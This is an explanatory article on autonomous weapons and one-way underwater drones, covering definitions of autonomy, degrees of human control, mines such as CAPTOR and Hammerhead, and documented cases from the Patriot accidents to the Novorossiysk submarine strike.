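# Autonomous weapons that choose their own targets, and the case of a kamikaze strike on a nuclear-powered submarine

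## What are autonomous weapons and kamikaze strikes?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It differs from a remotely piloted drone, which a person steers and fires, and from an ordinary guided missile, which homes in on a target that a person has picked. Some autonomous weapons, such as the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, are decades old. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise what their sensors detect, and governments, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether to permit, regulate or ban them.

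A kamikaze strike, or one-way strike, is an attack in which an uncrewed vehicle is itself the weapon and is destroyed in the explosion. An autonomous uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), a submersible with nobody aboard, could carry out such a strike by hunting for a nuclear-powered submarine and blowing itself up against the hull. A newspaper report on Chinese robotic submarines brought the idea to public attention in July 2018. The case is hard to judge because the usual arguments about autonomous weapons don't all apply equally. The most common worry, that these weapons will kill bystanders, carries less weight in the deep ocean than in a city because hardly any civilians are there. But the target probably belongs to a state with nuclear weapons, and it may be carrying some.

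International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, governs whom and what the parties to a war may attack and how. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on AI in armed conflict, lists necessity, distinction and proportionality among the law's principles. Roughly, attackers need a military purpose, must aim at fighters and military objects rather than civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

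The main forum for new rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. It prohibits or restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts possible rules. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a rule.

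### Identify, select, engage

Most definitions of autonomous weapons are based on function. A weapon is autonomous if, by itself, it detects an object, identifies it, selects it as a target and engages it (uses force against it), however simple or sophisticated its workings.

Engineers and commanders give an autonomous weapon a target profile, which is a set of sensor readings to treat as a target. The weapon selects a target and attacks when its own readings match the profile, without anything like deliberation. The profile can be as crude as the magnetic field of a ship passing overhead or as elaborate as a neural network's classification of a recording of propeller noise.

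Most people borrow their definition from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The previous version, from 2012, had "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "human" had been dropped, but also noted that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no practical difference. A bigger revision may be coming, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in September, and no new text appears to have come out by early October, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

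For a long time, international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, noted. In 2026 the GGE agreed on one, though only for *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood, quotes the core of that definition, which is that such a system can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

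The two definitions are close. The GGE lists identification as a separate step, while the Department of Defense includes it in selection, which its glossary defines as identifying a target for engagement. Only the GGE mentions loss of life; the American definition also covers non-lethal force and weapons aimed only at equipment. The American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator is watching and could override. It is less clear whether the GGE wording quoted by Lundgren and Wood covers a system whose operator could have stepped in but did not. A UUV that sinks a crewed submarine while out of contact with any operator meets both definitions.

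### The complaint that both are too broad

Lundgren and Wood think that both definitions are far too broad. Taken literally, the American definition covers missiles that home in on radar transmitters, missile-defence batteries and even landmines. Because it doesn't require a machine, it also covers combat dogs and the incendiary-carrying bats that American researchers worked on in the Second World War. If "engage" is read loosely enough, it could even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and posts propaganda at them. They think the GGE's definition is still too broad despite its phrase about loss of life, because even a system built only to shoot down missiles could kill people with falling wreckage.

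They also object that the definition is too narrow. A system that "can" select and engage targets must be in working order, so on a strict reading a broken autonomous weapon falls outside the definition and any regulation that relies on it.

Some of this objection applies more to the one-sentence definition than to the directive as a whole. The Department of Defense explicitly excludes mines and cyberspace capabilities from the directive's scope, so the landmine isn't covered and the chatbot probably isn't either. The objection is a good warning against copying the definition into a treaty without the exclusions.

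Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This test was so strict that the ministry could truthfully say it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think that was its purpose. They also discuss a definition that Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal. They object that a weapon that rewrites its own behaviour in the field could never pass the legal review required for new weapons. A definition that includes this ability would therefore settle the debate over a ban in advance. Lundgren and Wood are right that a definition should not do this, but they overstate the charge against Taddeo and Blanchard,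 because in the passage they quote, a system "may" have the power to change its own rules but does not have to.

Lundgren and Wood instead offer the standard definition with two corrections. An autonomous weapon system must be "machine-based", and it must be able to identify, select and engage targets "if properly functioning". They call this a base definition, to which lawyers or engineers should add whatever their purpose requires. Nearly everyone starts from the same functions, so the dispute is only about how much more one has to specify before saying anything useful. For the submarine case, the additions would be that the weapon works under water, destroys itself, attacks a crewed vessel and may be out of contact when it does so.

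### How much a person still controls

Human control means a person's ability to understand, limit, supervise and stop what a weapon does. Control comes in degrees, and it helps to distinguish four arrangements.

A person steers a remote-controlled vehicle and triggers its attack. The vehicle has sensors and motors but does not select targets. The American directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance over a wire.

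A weapon under human approval may search for, track and even rank possible targets, but it attacks only what a person has chosen. The Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous. The person can choose the target well before impact. A "fire and forget" missile, which finds its own way after launch, still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses it so that the chosen target is probably the only one in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The category therefore depends on how the crew uses the weapon as well as on its hardware. A homing torpedo is semi-autonomous when the crew fires it at a submarine it has located, but the same torpedo starts to look autonomous if the crew fires it into water where it has located nothing, hoping the torpedo will find a target.

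A weapon under human supervision picks targets and attacks them unless a person intervenes, whereas one under human approval attacks only if a person agrees. Other weapons operate with no human action after launch, so nobody approves or vetoes their attacks. The American directive treats both these weapons and supervised ones as autonomous.

Human approval is harder to distinguish from autonomy when a person selects a group of targets. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and the weapon then attacks its members. A general class, or a particular model of tank or aircraft, does not qualify. The submarine case is fairly clear at the extremes. An operator who orders a weapon to sink a submarine being tracked off the coast has selected the target, while an order to sink any submarine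 of a given class leaves the selection to the weapon.

The cases in between are much less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same problem is likely to be worse under water, because a UUV is slow and its target keeps moving. If the vehicle finds a submarine two days after a commander selected one, somebody has to explain why it is the same submarine.

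Much of the literature instead describes a person as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", but writers disagree on which weapons each term covers. Just Security matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to supervised ones. *Warfare* equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous, and gives as an example a self-aiming rifle that fires only at a target a person has selected, which in the Pentagon's scheme would be a case of human approval. Two people who agree that a human must stay "on the loop" may therefore disagree about whether the person or the weapon chooses the target.

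*Warfare* shows how limited supervision can be with the example of a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving within a certain area. A commander can switch the gun off, so in a sense a person supervises it. But it reacts so much faster than a person that the off switch does little to protect whoever walks into the area first. *Warfare* concludes that supervised and fully autonomous weapons differ in degree. For a submerged vehicle, supervision would be limited more by communication than by speed, because a person can veto a strike only if the link to the vehicle works.

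It is also impossible to tell how much control a human has over a weapon from the hardware alone. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The same hardware could be used either way, depending on the owner's rules.

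Governments mostly avoid specifying how much human control they require. The American directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this with "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's. The vagueness is at least partly deliberate. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level varies with the weapon's surroundings. But the vagueness also leads to imprecise claims. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines weapons that need no operator after activation and lays out how senior officials may approve them.

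### Software that only recommends

Much military AI only sifts drone video, intercepted signals or sonar recordings and presents a person with a list of likely targets. If the person actually makes the decision, the system is not an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense classes "cuing" potential targets to operators and ranking targets already selected as semi-autonomous functions, provided that the operator keeps control over the choice.

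*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, whichever drone or missile carries out the strike. This argument is strong when the software does select the target. If a program chooses the submarine and a separate vehicle only follows instructions to hit it, a definition that covers only the vehicle leaves out the autonomy. When a person chooses from the program's suggestions, it matters more whether they have enough time and information to disagree, because a hurried click counts as human approval but may give them very little control.

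### The report of July 2018

On 22 July 2018 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published Stephen Chen's *China military develops robotic submarines to launch a new era of sea power*. Citing scientists involved in the work, Chen described large, fairly cheap uncrewed submarines that would scout, lay mines and make "suicide attacks against enemy vessels". China expected to deploy them in the early 2020s, mainly to counter American forces in the South China Sea and the western Pacific.

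The line about nuclear-powered submarines came from a researcher whom the newspaper did not name. The Daily Express, a British tabloid, reproduces the remarks in *China prepares ROBOT SUBMARINES for 'suicide missions' on enemy targets* and credits them to the *Post*. The researcher said that the AI "has no soul" and so suits this kind of job. According to the researcher, the submarine could be told to "take down a nuclear-powered submarine or other high-value targets" and "can even perform a kamikaze strike".

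An anonymous remark relayed by a tabloid is weak evidence about any actual weapon, but the project behind it has better support. Chen's own text mentions suicide attacks. Lin Yang, the official who directed marine technology equipment at the Shenyang Institute of Automation, told the *Post* on the record, "Yes, we are doing it," according to the Inquirer's *Chinese military creates AI submarines to challenge 'strategic advantage'* (2018). China also had a plausible motive. The National Interest's *We've Got the Details on China's Submarine Drones* cites a 2016 Pentagon assessment that China still lacked a robust capability against submarines, either near its coast or in deep water. Asia Times reported that the Chinese military dismissed the foreign speculation about the submarines as "overblown and confrontational", which criticizes the tone of the speculation but doesn't quite deny it.

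Later retellings of the report tend to omit its caveat. The researchers Chen cited said that the first vehicles would have limits and start with simple tasks, and that commanders would still make the final decision on whether to attack. Luo Yuesheng, an automation expert at Harbin Engineering University, doubted that a robot could understand or handle everything that happens under water.

The caveat about a commander's "final decision" can be reconciled in two ways with the article's statement that the submarines could by design complete missions without human intervention. The vehicle might contact a commander for approval before each attack, in which case it would not be an autonomous weapon. Or a commander might make the "final decision" before the vehicle leaves port, by ordering it to destroy any submarine it finds in a given area. This second vehicle would be autonomous under the American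 definition, even though a human had decided to attack. Chen mentions periodic contact with a ground command for updates, which is compatible with either. The 2018 report is evidence that people were working on such vehicles and thinking about one-way attacks, but it does not establish that anyone had decided to let the machine pick the target.

### What "kamikaze" means for a machine

The word "kamikaze" comes from the Japanese pilots who crashed their planes into enemy ships in the Second World War (Synergia Foundation, *Submarines weaponized with AI*, 2018). A kamikaze machine uses the same method. It carries its explosive to the target, goes off on impact or close by, and does not come back. The original attacks were shocking because a person flew to certain death. Nobody is aboard the UUV, so there is no sacrifice, and "suicide" is only a figure of speech. The remark that AI has no soul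 does not distinguish the UUV from an ordinary torpedo.

The word "kamikaze" also doesn't indicate who chose the target. A weapon can be one-way, autonomous, both or neither. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a one-way weapon that waits or searches in an area before it attacks. A person largely piloted earlier versions until the final dive. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is one-way and, according to Just Security, arguably autonomous. The Phalanx gun on American warships can select and engage incoming missiles by itself, but it is not one-way. A remotely piloted drone that fires a missile and flies home is neither one-way nor autonomous.

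In Chen's account, the Chinese submarines would also normally go out, do their work and return to base, so a kamikaze strike is one of several orders they could be given. A UUV given that order most closely resembles three older kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | Who picks the target | When | Can anyone call the attack off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Normally the crew that fires it | Shortly before firing | Yes, if it trails a guidance wire and the wire holds; otherwise usually not |
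| Sea mine | The minelayer picks the place and the trigger settings; the first vessel to match them becomes the target | Perhaps months after laying | Rarely, unless the mine has a remote off switch or a timer |
| Loitering munition | An operator or the onboard software, depending on the model and its settings | During the flight | Often, as long as the radio link lasts |
| One-way UUV | A commander before launch, or the onboard software on the spot | Between launch and days or weeks later | Only if a message can reach it in time |

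A UUV ordered to sink one particular submarine resembles a very slow, long-range torpedo, but one ordered to sink any submarine that fits a profile is closer to a mine that searches for targets. Oddly, the American directive excludes mines but would presumably apply to a UUV that does the same job under its own power. That mobility matters, though, because a mine threatens the water where it was laid, while a UUV can carry the threat elsewhere, including to places its owner never intended if it makes a navigation error.

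### High-value targets and nuclear submarines

A high-value target is one whose loss would matter greatly to the enemy. Aircraft carriers and submarines are the standard naval examples because they are expensive, few in number and slow to replace. The term describes a target's military worth and does not imply that attacking it is lawful or wise. One-way strikes on such targets are appealing because even several uncrewed vehicles cost far less than a submarine, so an attacker can accept some failures before one succeeds.

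A nuclear-powered submarine is driven by a reactor, which needs no air, so it can stay submerged for months, while a diesel-electric submarine must regularly surface or raise a mast to get air for its engines. A submarine can be nuclear-powered without being nuclear-armed (carrying nuclear weapons), or the reverse. Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, plans to operate nuclear-powered submarines, and the Soviet Union once put nuclear missiles on diesel-electric ones.

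Nuclear-powered submarines come in two main kinds. An attack submarine (SSN) hunts ships and other submarines, and may carry conventional missiles for targets on land. A ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) carries long-range nuclear missiles and tries to stay undetected on patrol. DW, the German broadcaster, lists these missiles as one of the three pillars of nuclear deterrence, along with land-based intercontinental missiles and strategic bombers. Because the submarine is hard to find, it gives its owner a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. A navy can also put nuclear warheads on the cruise missiles or torpedoes of an attack submarine.

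The researcher in 2018 spoke only of "a nuclear-powered submarine", which could mean either an attack submarine or a ballistic-missile submarine. Sinking an attack submarine would kill its crew, usually more than a hundred people, and deprive the enemy of a major warship. Sinking a ballistic-missile submarine would also remove part of a nuclear power's force for retaliating against a nuclear attack. A target profile based only on the presence of a reactor would match either kind.

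## Which weapons of this kind exist, and what have they done?

Navies used weapons that attack without a person approving each target long before anyone associated them with AI. The oldest is the contact mine, which explodes when a hull touches it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), puts such mines at the lowest end of the autonomy spectrum. Later weapons added sensors and computers, so their makers could define targets more narrowly than by contact alone.

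Ship defence systems are the most familiar example. The Phalanx gun, in American service since 1980, has its own radar and in automatic mode fires at objects that approach the ship fast and on a threatening course. The larger Aegis system, which guides missiles against aircraft and ballistic missiles, engages whatever matches its stored signatures. Engineers write these criteria, and the ship's commander decides when to switch on automatic mode. These systems probably attract so little protest because they usually target missiles, which have nobody aboard, and because the crew has only seconds to react.

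They have still hit the wrong thing. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, locked on to the strips and fired, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was seriously hurt.

Radar-seeking munitions work on a similar principle against targets on land. The crew that launches an Israeli Harpy chooses the search area and the types of radar signal to attack. The munition circles there until its receiver picks up a match, then dives at the source. Few things other than military radars emit such signals, so the target profile is narrow in that sense. But it doesn't cover what is next to the radar, and the launch crew may not know what is there.

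### CAPTOR and Hammerhead

The closest ancestor of a submarine-hunting UUV is CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), an American mine in service from 1979 to 2001. Each mine was a container holding a Mark 46 homing torpedo. Aircraft or submarines laid the mines in a barrier across deep water, and each container floated upright above its anchor at a preset depth, according to Military Periscope, a defence reference service. The container also held a "threat analyzer" and a library of acoustic signatures, the characteristic sounds of different vessels.

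When a submarine passed, the mine's passive sonar (which only receives sound) picked it up and the analyser compared the sound with the library. If the analyser identified a hostile submarine, the container released the torpedo, which homed in on the target from up to about 7 kilometres away. *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page from the VP-4 Association, a veterans' group, adds that the designers meant the mine to attack only submerged targets and to ignore surface ships and the signatures of friendly submarines.

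People made all the important choices about CAPTOR's targets in advance. Somebody compiled the sound library, engineers decided how a recording had to match it, and naval planners chose the location, the depth and the delay before the mine armed itself. UNIDIR points out that the target signatures never changed once the mine was in the water, and that no human was "in the loop" at the moment of attack. CAPTOR would count as an autonomous weapon under the American directive if the directive did not exclude mines.

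The US Navy wanted to lay barriers of CAPTOR mines between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines would pass on their way into the Atlantic. Many of those submarines were nuclear-powered, and some carried nuclear missiles. So for two decades the United States owned a weapon that could attack a nuclear-powered submarine without anyone approving the attack. There seems to be no record of a CAPTOR attacking a submarine in war, so it was apparently never tested in combat whether the mine could tell a hostile submarine from a friendly one, as it was designed to do.

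UNIDIR asks whether CAPTOR raised so few concerns about human control because it could hardly move. That explanation is plausible, but it would not apply to a UUV, which is mobile.

The US Navy is now buying a successor called Hammerhead, also a moored container, which holds a modified Mark 54 torpedo. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026) describes acoustic sensors that detect and classify submarines, and onboard processing that determines whether a contact is hostile. If it is, the mine releases the torpedo. The mine also has a communications module that can receive updates or transmit its status. This could give a commander some control after the mine is laid, which CAPTOR didn't allow, but it isn't clear whether the commander could call off an attack.

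Accounts differ on how Hammerhead reaches its position. Scott, in *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*, reports that the navy's original request described delivery by a UUV, partly so that it could lay mines secretly. Military Periscope names the Orca, a large American UUV, as the vehicle. But Military & Aerospace Electronics says that surface ships and submarines lay the mine today, with UUVs and aircraft as possible future options. An Orca carrying Hammerheads would be an uncrewed vehicle laying weapons that attack submarines on their own. This is close to what the 2018 report on Chinese robotic submarines described, except that the Orca would survive.

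General Dynamics won the first Hammerhead contract, worth $92.9 million, in September 2021. The navy had asked for five prototypes, with an option for up to 80 more. In February 2026 it ordered another $21.5 million of components, with work due to finish by January 2027. Al Defaiya's *U.S. Navy Confirms Plans to Boost Production of Anti-Submarine Mines* (2026) reports that the navy gave notice on 13 March of plans to increase production. According to Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy to increase production of anti-submarine mines*, the fleet needs the extra mines from fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Hammerhead is no longer just a concept, but production contracts don't show that the navy has laid any of the mines.

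### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait fired on a British Tornado returning from a mission. A British board of inquiry found that the aircraft's flight path had met the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operators' screen showed a missile heading straight for them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have corrected the mistake. They had about a minute to decide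 whether to fire.

A person made that decision, so the attack wasn't autonomous in the sense used here, but it is one of the best-documented examples of a target profile matching the wrong object. The board thought the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. It also found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats and not enough on spotting false alarms.

An American F-16 pilot later fired at a radar after his instruments warned him that it had locked on to him. He hit a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

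In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board called the system's operating protocol largely automatic, said the army had trained operators to trust the software, and recommended giving them more involvement and control. The batteries had also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently with success, so two of the eleven engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. This was partly because the sky was full of coalition aircraft and almost empty of Iraqi ones. In those conditions, even a very low rate of misidentification will produce mostly friendly victims. A UUV would face a similar problem in any waters where most of the submarines belonged to its own side or to neutral countries.

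### The Kargu-2 in Libya

For several years, a 2020 episode in Libya was the usual candidate for the first autonomous attack on people. In March 2021, a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described how forces of the government in Tripoli had driven back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. According to the panel, the systems' users had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

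The panel did not establish that a robot had hunted down and killed people on its own initiative, although many news reports concluded this. It described how the weapon could operate but did not document which mode anyone used in a particular attack. The word "or" also leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone hit any given convoy. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, with or without an operator.

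STM's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a company's sales material about autonomous modes is no better evidence of what happened in Libya. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether an autonomous attack took place there.

### Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine has produced much more evidence, mostly of partial autonomy. In *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, Furgolle (2026) observes that people still remotely pilot, operate or supervise many of the drones there. He takes this as a sign that military autonomy is still at a very early stage.

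The most common autonomous function guides a drone through the last part of an attack, when jamming often breaks the radio link. An operator locks on to a vehicle in the video feed, and software keeps the drone pointed at that vehicle if the link fails. Both sides were using such equipment by 2025. Under the American directive, these drones are semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target.

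Longer missions can combine remote control with autonomy. On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian bombers on their airfields with drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. The SBU said that operators flew the drones, and that those that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. Well before the attack, people had chosen the airfields and the kind of aircraft to target.

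A Russian attack drone called the V2U may go further. Also in June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis saying that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a computing module made by the American company Nvidia, and could navigate by comparing its camera's pictures with stored images of the terrain. If this is accurate, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under either of the standard definitions. But the analysis comes from Russia's enemy, and taking a captured drone apart can show only what it was capable of. There seems to be no reliable public count of how often V2Us have chosen targets without an operator, or how often they chose correctly.

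### The large underwater vehicles

Furgolle finds even less autonomy under water, where "autonomous" drones are in practice mostly remotely operated or supervised. So far, militaries have used them mostly for unarmed work. UNIDIR dates the first use of autonomous underwater vehicles in mine warfare to 2003, at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. Navies also use them to map the seabed and gather intelligence. DARPA, the American military research agency, funded an uncrewed surface ship, Sea Hunter, to trail quiet diesel-electric submarines for months at a time, but not to attack them.

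Governments are nevertheless paying for much larger vehicles, because they can travel farther and carry more. Most of the figures below come from *China's Undersea Strategy* (2026), which the political scientist Michael Horowitz submitted as testimony to a US congressional commission. He warns that public information about the Chinese programmes is limited and that his conclusions are tentative.

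| Vehicle | Length and diameter | Range | Speed | Missions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's two largest designs | About 40 m by 2–3 m | 18,500 km (reported) | 37 km/h (claimed) | Long patrols, surveillance, minelaying, launching torpedoes and smaller UUVs | In sea trials in autumn 2025 |
| China's AJX-002 | 17–20 m by over 1 m; accounts differ | About 1,850 km or more (estimate) | Up to 56 km/h (estimate) | Surveillance, possibly mines or torpedoes | On parade in September 2025 |
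| US Orca | 26 m by 2.6 m | 12,000 km | 15 km/h | Surveillance, minelaying, electronic warfare, attacks on ships and submarines | First test vehicle delivered in December 2023 |
| Australia's Ghost Shark | 12 m by 2–3 m | 1,600 km | 13 km/h | Surveillance, strike, anti-submarine warfare, mine countermeasures, seabed warfare | First delivery to the navy by November 2025 |

Several of these numbers are doubtful. Horowitz gives the AJX-002's length as 17 metres in one place and 18 to 20 in another, and infers its range from its size. The claimed speeds are also hard to reconcile with the ranges. Furgolle says that underwater drones generally cruise at 5 to 10 knots (roughly 9 to 19 km/h) to save energy. Water resistance rises roughly with the square of speed, so a vehicle travelling at 20 knots uses about sixteen times as much energy per kilometre as at 5 knots. Even if the 40-metre designs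 can reach their claimed speed and their reported range, they almost certainly can't do both on the same trip. Furgolle also lists the Ghost Shark at 3 tons, but a hull with the dimensions in the table would displace more than ten times that when submerged.

The status of the Chinese vehicles is also uncertain. Horowitz reports that China was testing both 40-metre designs in the South China Sea in autumn 2025. He writes that at least one of them appeared in the September parade, but the two large vehicles he identifies from it, the AJX-002 and the HSU-100, are only about half that long. In *Statement for the Record*, submitted to the same commission, Erickson (2026) says that China's navy has begun to integrate UUVs into its operational force or is about to, and that the navy's experts generally think they are behind the Americans. The scientists quoted in 2018 expected to deploy large robotic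 submarines in the early 2020s, which now looks somewhat optimistic.

None of the vehicles in the table's four programmes is publicly described as a kamikaze weapon. They carry other weapons and are meant to return. Horowitz considers a much smaller Chinese vehicle, the HSU-001, unsuitable for underwater combat unless China configured it for a one-way strike. It is about 5 metres long and first appeared in public in 2019. A mid-sized Chinese model, the 11.5-metre UUV-300, can launch torpedoes, but Horowitz found little news of it after an arms fair in 2024.

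Cost is a likely reason. Furgolle distinguishes drones that their owners expect to reuse from "attritable" ones, which they can afford to lose occasionally, and expendable ones, which include kamikaze drones. He puts a military-grade underwater glider, a slow and unarmed survey vehicle, at about €250,000, and a Shahed, the one-way attack drone that Russia flies into Ukrainian cities, at €100,000. A 40-metre submarine must cost far more than either. For a kamikaze strike far from home, it would make more sense for a navy to have a large UUV carry small expendable ones to the area. Horowitz lists launching smaller UUVs among the missions for the 40-metre designs.

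Russia's Poseidon is an exception to this pattern. Horowitz describes it as a nuclear-powered UUV, reportedly 24 metres long, with a range of 10,000 nautical miles and the ability to carry a conventional or nuclear payload. It is a one-way weapon despite its size. But Russia has presented it as a threat to coasts and aircraft carrier groups, and it does not seem to be meant for hunting submarines.

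Operators also lose underwater vehicles, large and small. Furgolle recounts that in 2021 Indonesian fishermen netted an unmarked glider that probably belonged to the Chinese military. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American UUV close to the ship operating it and returned it a few days later. Neither was armed, but fishermen or an enemy could also recover an expendable attack vehicle, quite possibly one with no markings to show who had sent it.

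### The strike at Novorossiysk

Uncrewed kamikaze boats date back at least to the First World War, when, as Furgolle notes, German forces steered remotely operated boats at British ships. On 15 December 2025, the SBU announced the first reported attack by an underwater drone on a submarine, saying it had struck a Russian vessel in the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk. Russia had moved many of its warships there from Crimea to protect them from Ukrainian attacks.

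The target, moored at a pier, was a Project 636.3 submarine, which NATO calls the Improved Kilo class. Submarines of this type are diesel-electric, about 74 metres long, and have a crew of 52. Euronews' *Ucrânia atingiu submersível russo com drones submarinos* (2025) reports that, according to the SBU, the submarine carried four launchers for Kalibr cruise missiles, which Russia has often fired at Ukraine. The SBU valued the vessel at about €340 million and said the explosion had caused critical damage and effectively put it out of action. TRT World's *Ukraine claims first underwater drone attack on Russian submarine* quotes a Ukrainian navy spokesman calling the attack "another turning point" in the naval war.

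Russia's Black Sea Fleet acknowledged an attack but denied any damage to its ships or submarines, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine* (2025).

Satellite pictures soon showed where the explosion had happened, but not the hull below the waterline. TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine’s Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) found that the blast had destroyed a large piece of the pier, less than 20 metres from the visible end of the submarine. The rear of a submarine of this class stays under water even when the vessel is on the surface. Militarnyi's *After the Drone Strike, Russians Failed to Tow the Damaged Kilo-Class Submarine* (2025) estimates that this hidden section is 10 to 15 metres long, which would put the explosion within about 10 metres of the stern.

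The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* (2025) concluded instead, from the same evidence, that the drone had struck the corner of the pier and missed the submarine. This appeared to support Russia's denial but was "by no means conclusive". A nearby underwater explosion can damage a propeller or rudder, so a miss does not rule out damage. Russia's video of the submarine afloat did not show the stern, the part closest to the blast.

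The evidence from the following days is mixed. Defense-Aerospace's *New Satellite Images Reveal Damage At Novorossiysk After Ukrainian Underwater Drone Attack* reported no oil on the water and no floating booms or salvage equipment about a day after the attack, which suggests that the submarine was in no immediate danger of sinking. By the end of the week, Kyiv Post's *Satellite Pix* reported that it had begun to leak oil and had not moved. Militarnyi noted that the Russians had towed away a neighbouring submarine but left this one. Despite the article's headline, nobody reported seeing a failed attempt to tow it. The article's claim that towing was probably impossible is an inference from the submarine's staying in place.

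The submarine was still there on 19 January 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show Russian sub still hasn’t moved* (2026) identified it as B-271 Kolpino, and Militarnyi's *Satellite Imagery* (2026) reported that Russia had been moving its other submarines at the base. The five weeks at the same pier cast doubt on Russia's claim that the vessel was undamaged and ready for action, but they don't prove Ukraine's claim, since a submarine can also stay in port for maintenance or because its navy is afraid to move it. Stern damage serious enough to keep it from sailing, but not to put it at risk of sinking, would fit most of the evidence, though no independent inspection or later assessment appears to have confirmed this.

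Very little is known about how the drone navigated. The SBU called it the Sub Sea Baby, a type not seen in public before, and TWZ found few details about its warhead or capabilities. Kyiv Post wrote that SBU operators "drove" it past the harbour barriers. That suggests remote control, but the journalist may have used the verb loosely. The Maritime Executive noted that the SBU's video seemed to come from a fixed camera inside the harbour. Ukraine therefore had a view of the scene, but it is unclear whether anyone used it to guide the drone.

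How the drone navigated may matter less than who chose its target. The submarine was stationary at a pier that appeared on commercial satellite images, and the SBU almost certainly selected it, or at least its berth, before the attack. If so, even a drone that steered itself all the way would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. The Novorossiysk attack is good evidence that a one-way UUV can get into a defended harbour in daylight. According to Defense-Aerospace's industry sources, the port's barriers were meant to stop fast surface drones, and a submerged vehicle could pass under or around them. But the attack provides almost no evidence about whether a machine could find and correctly identify a submarine on patrol in the open sea.

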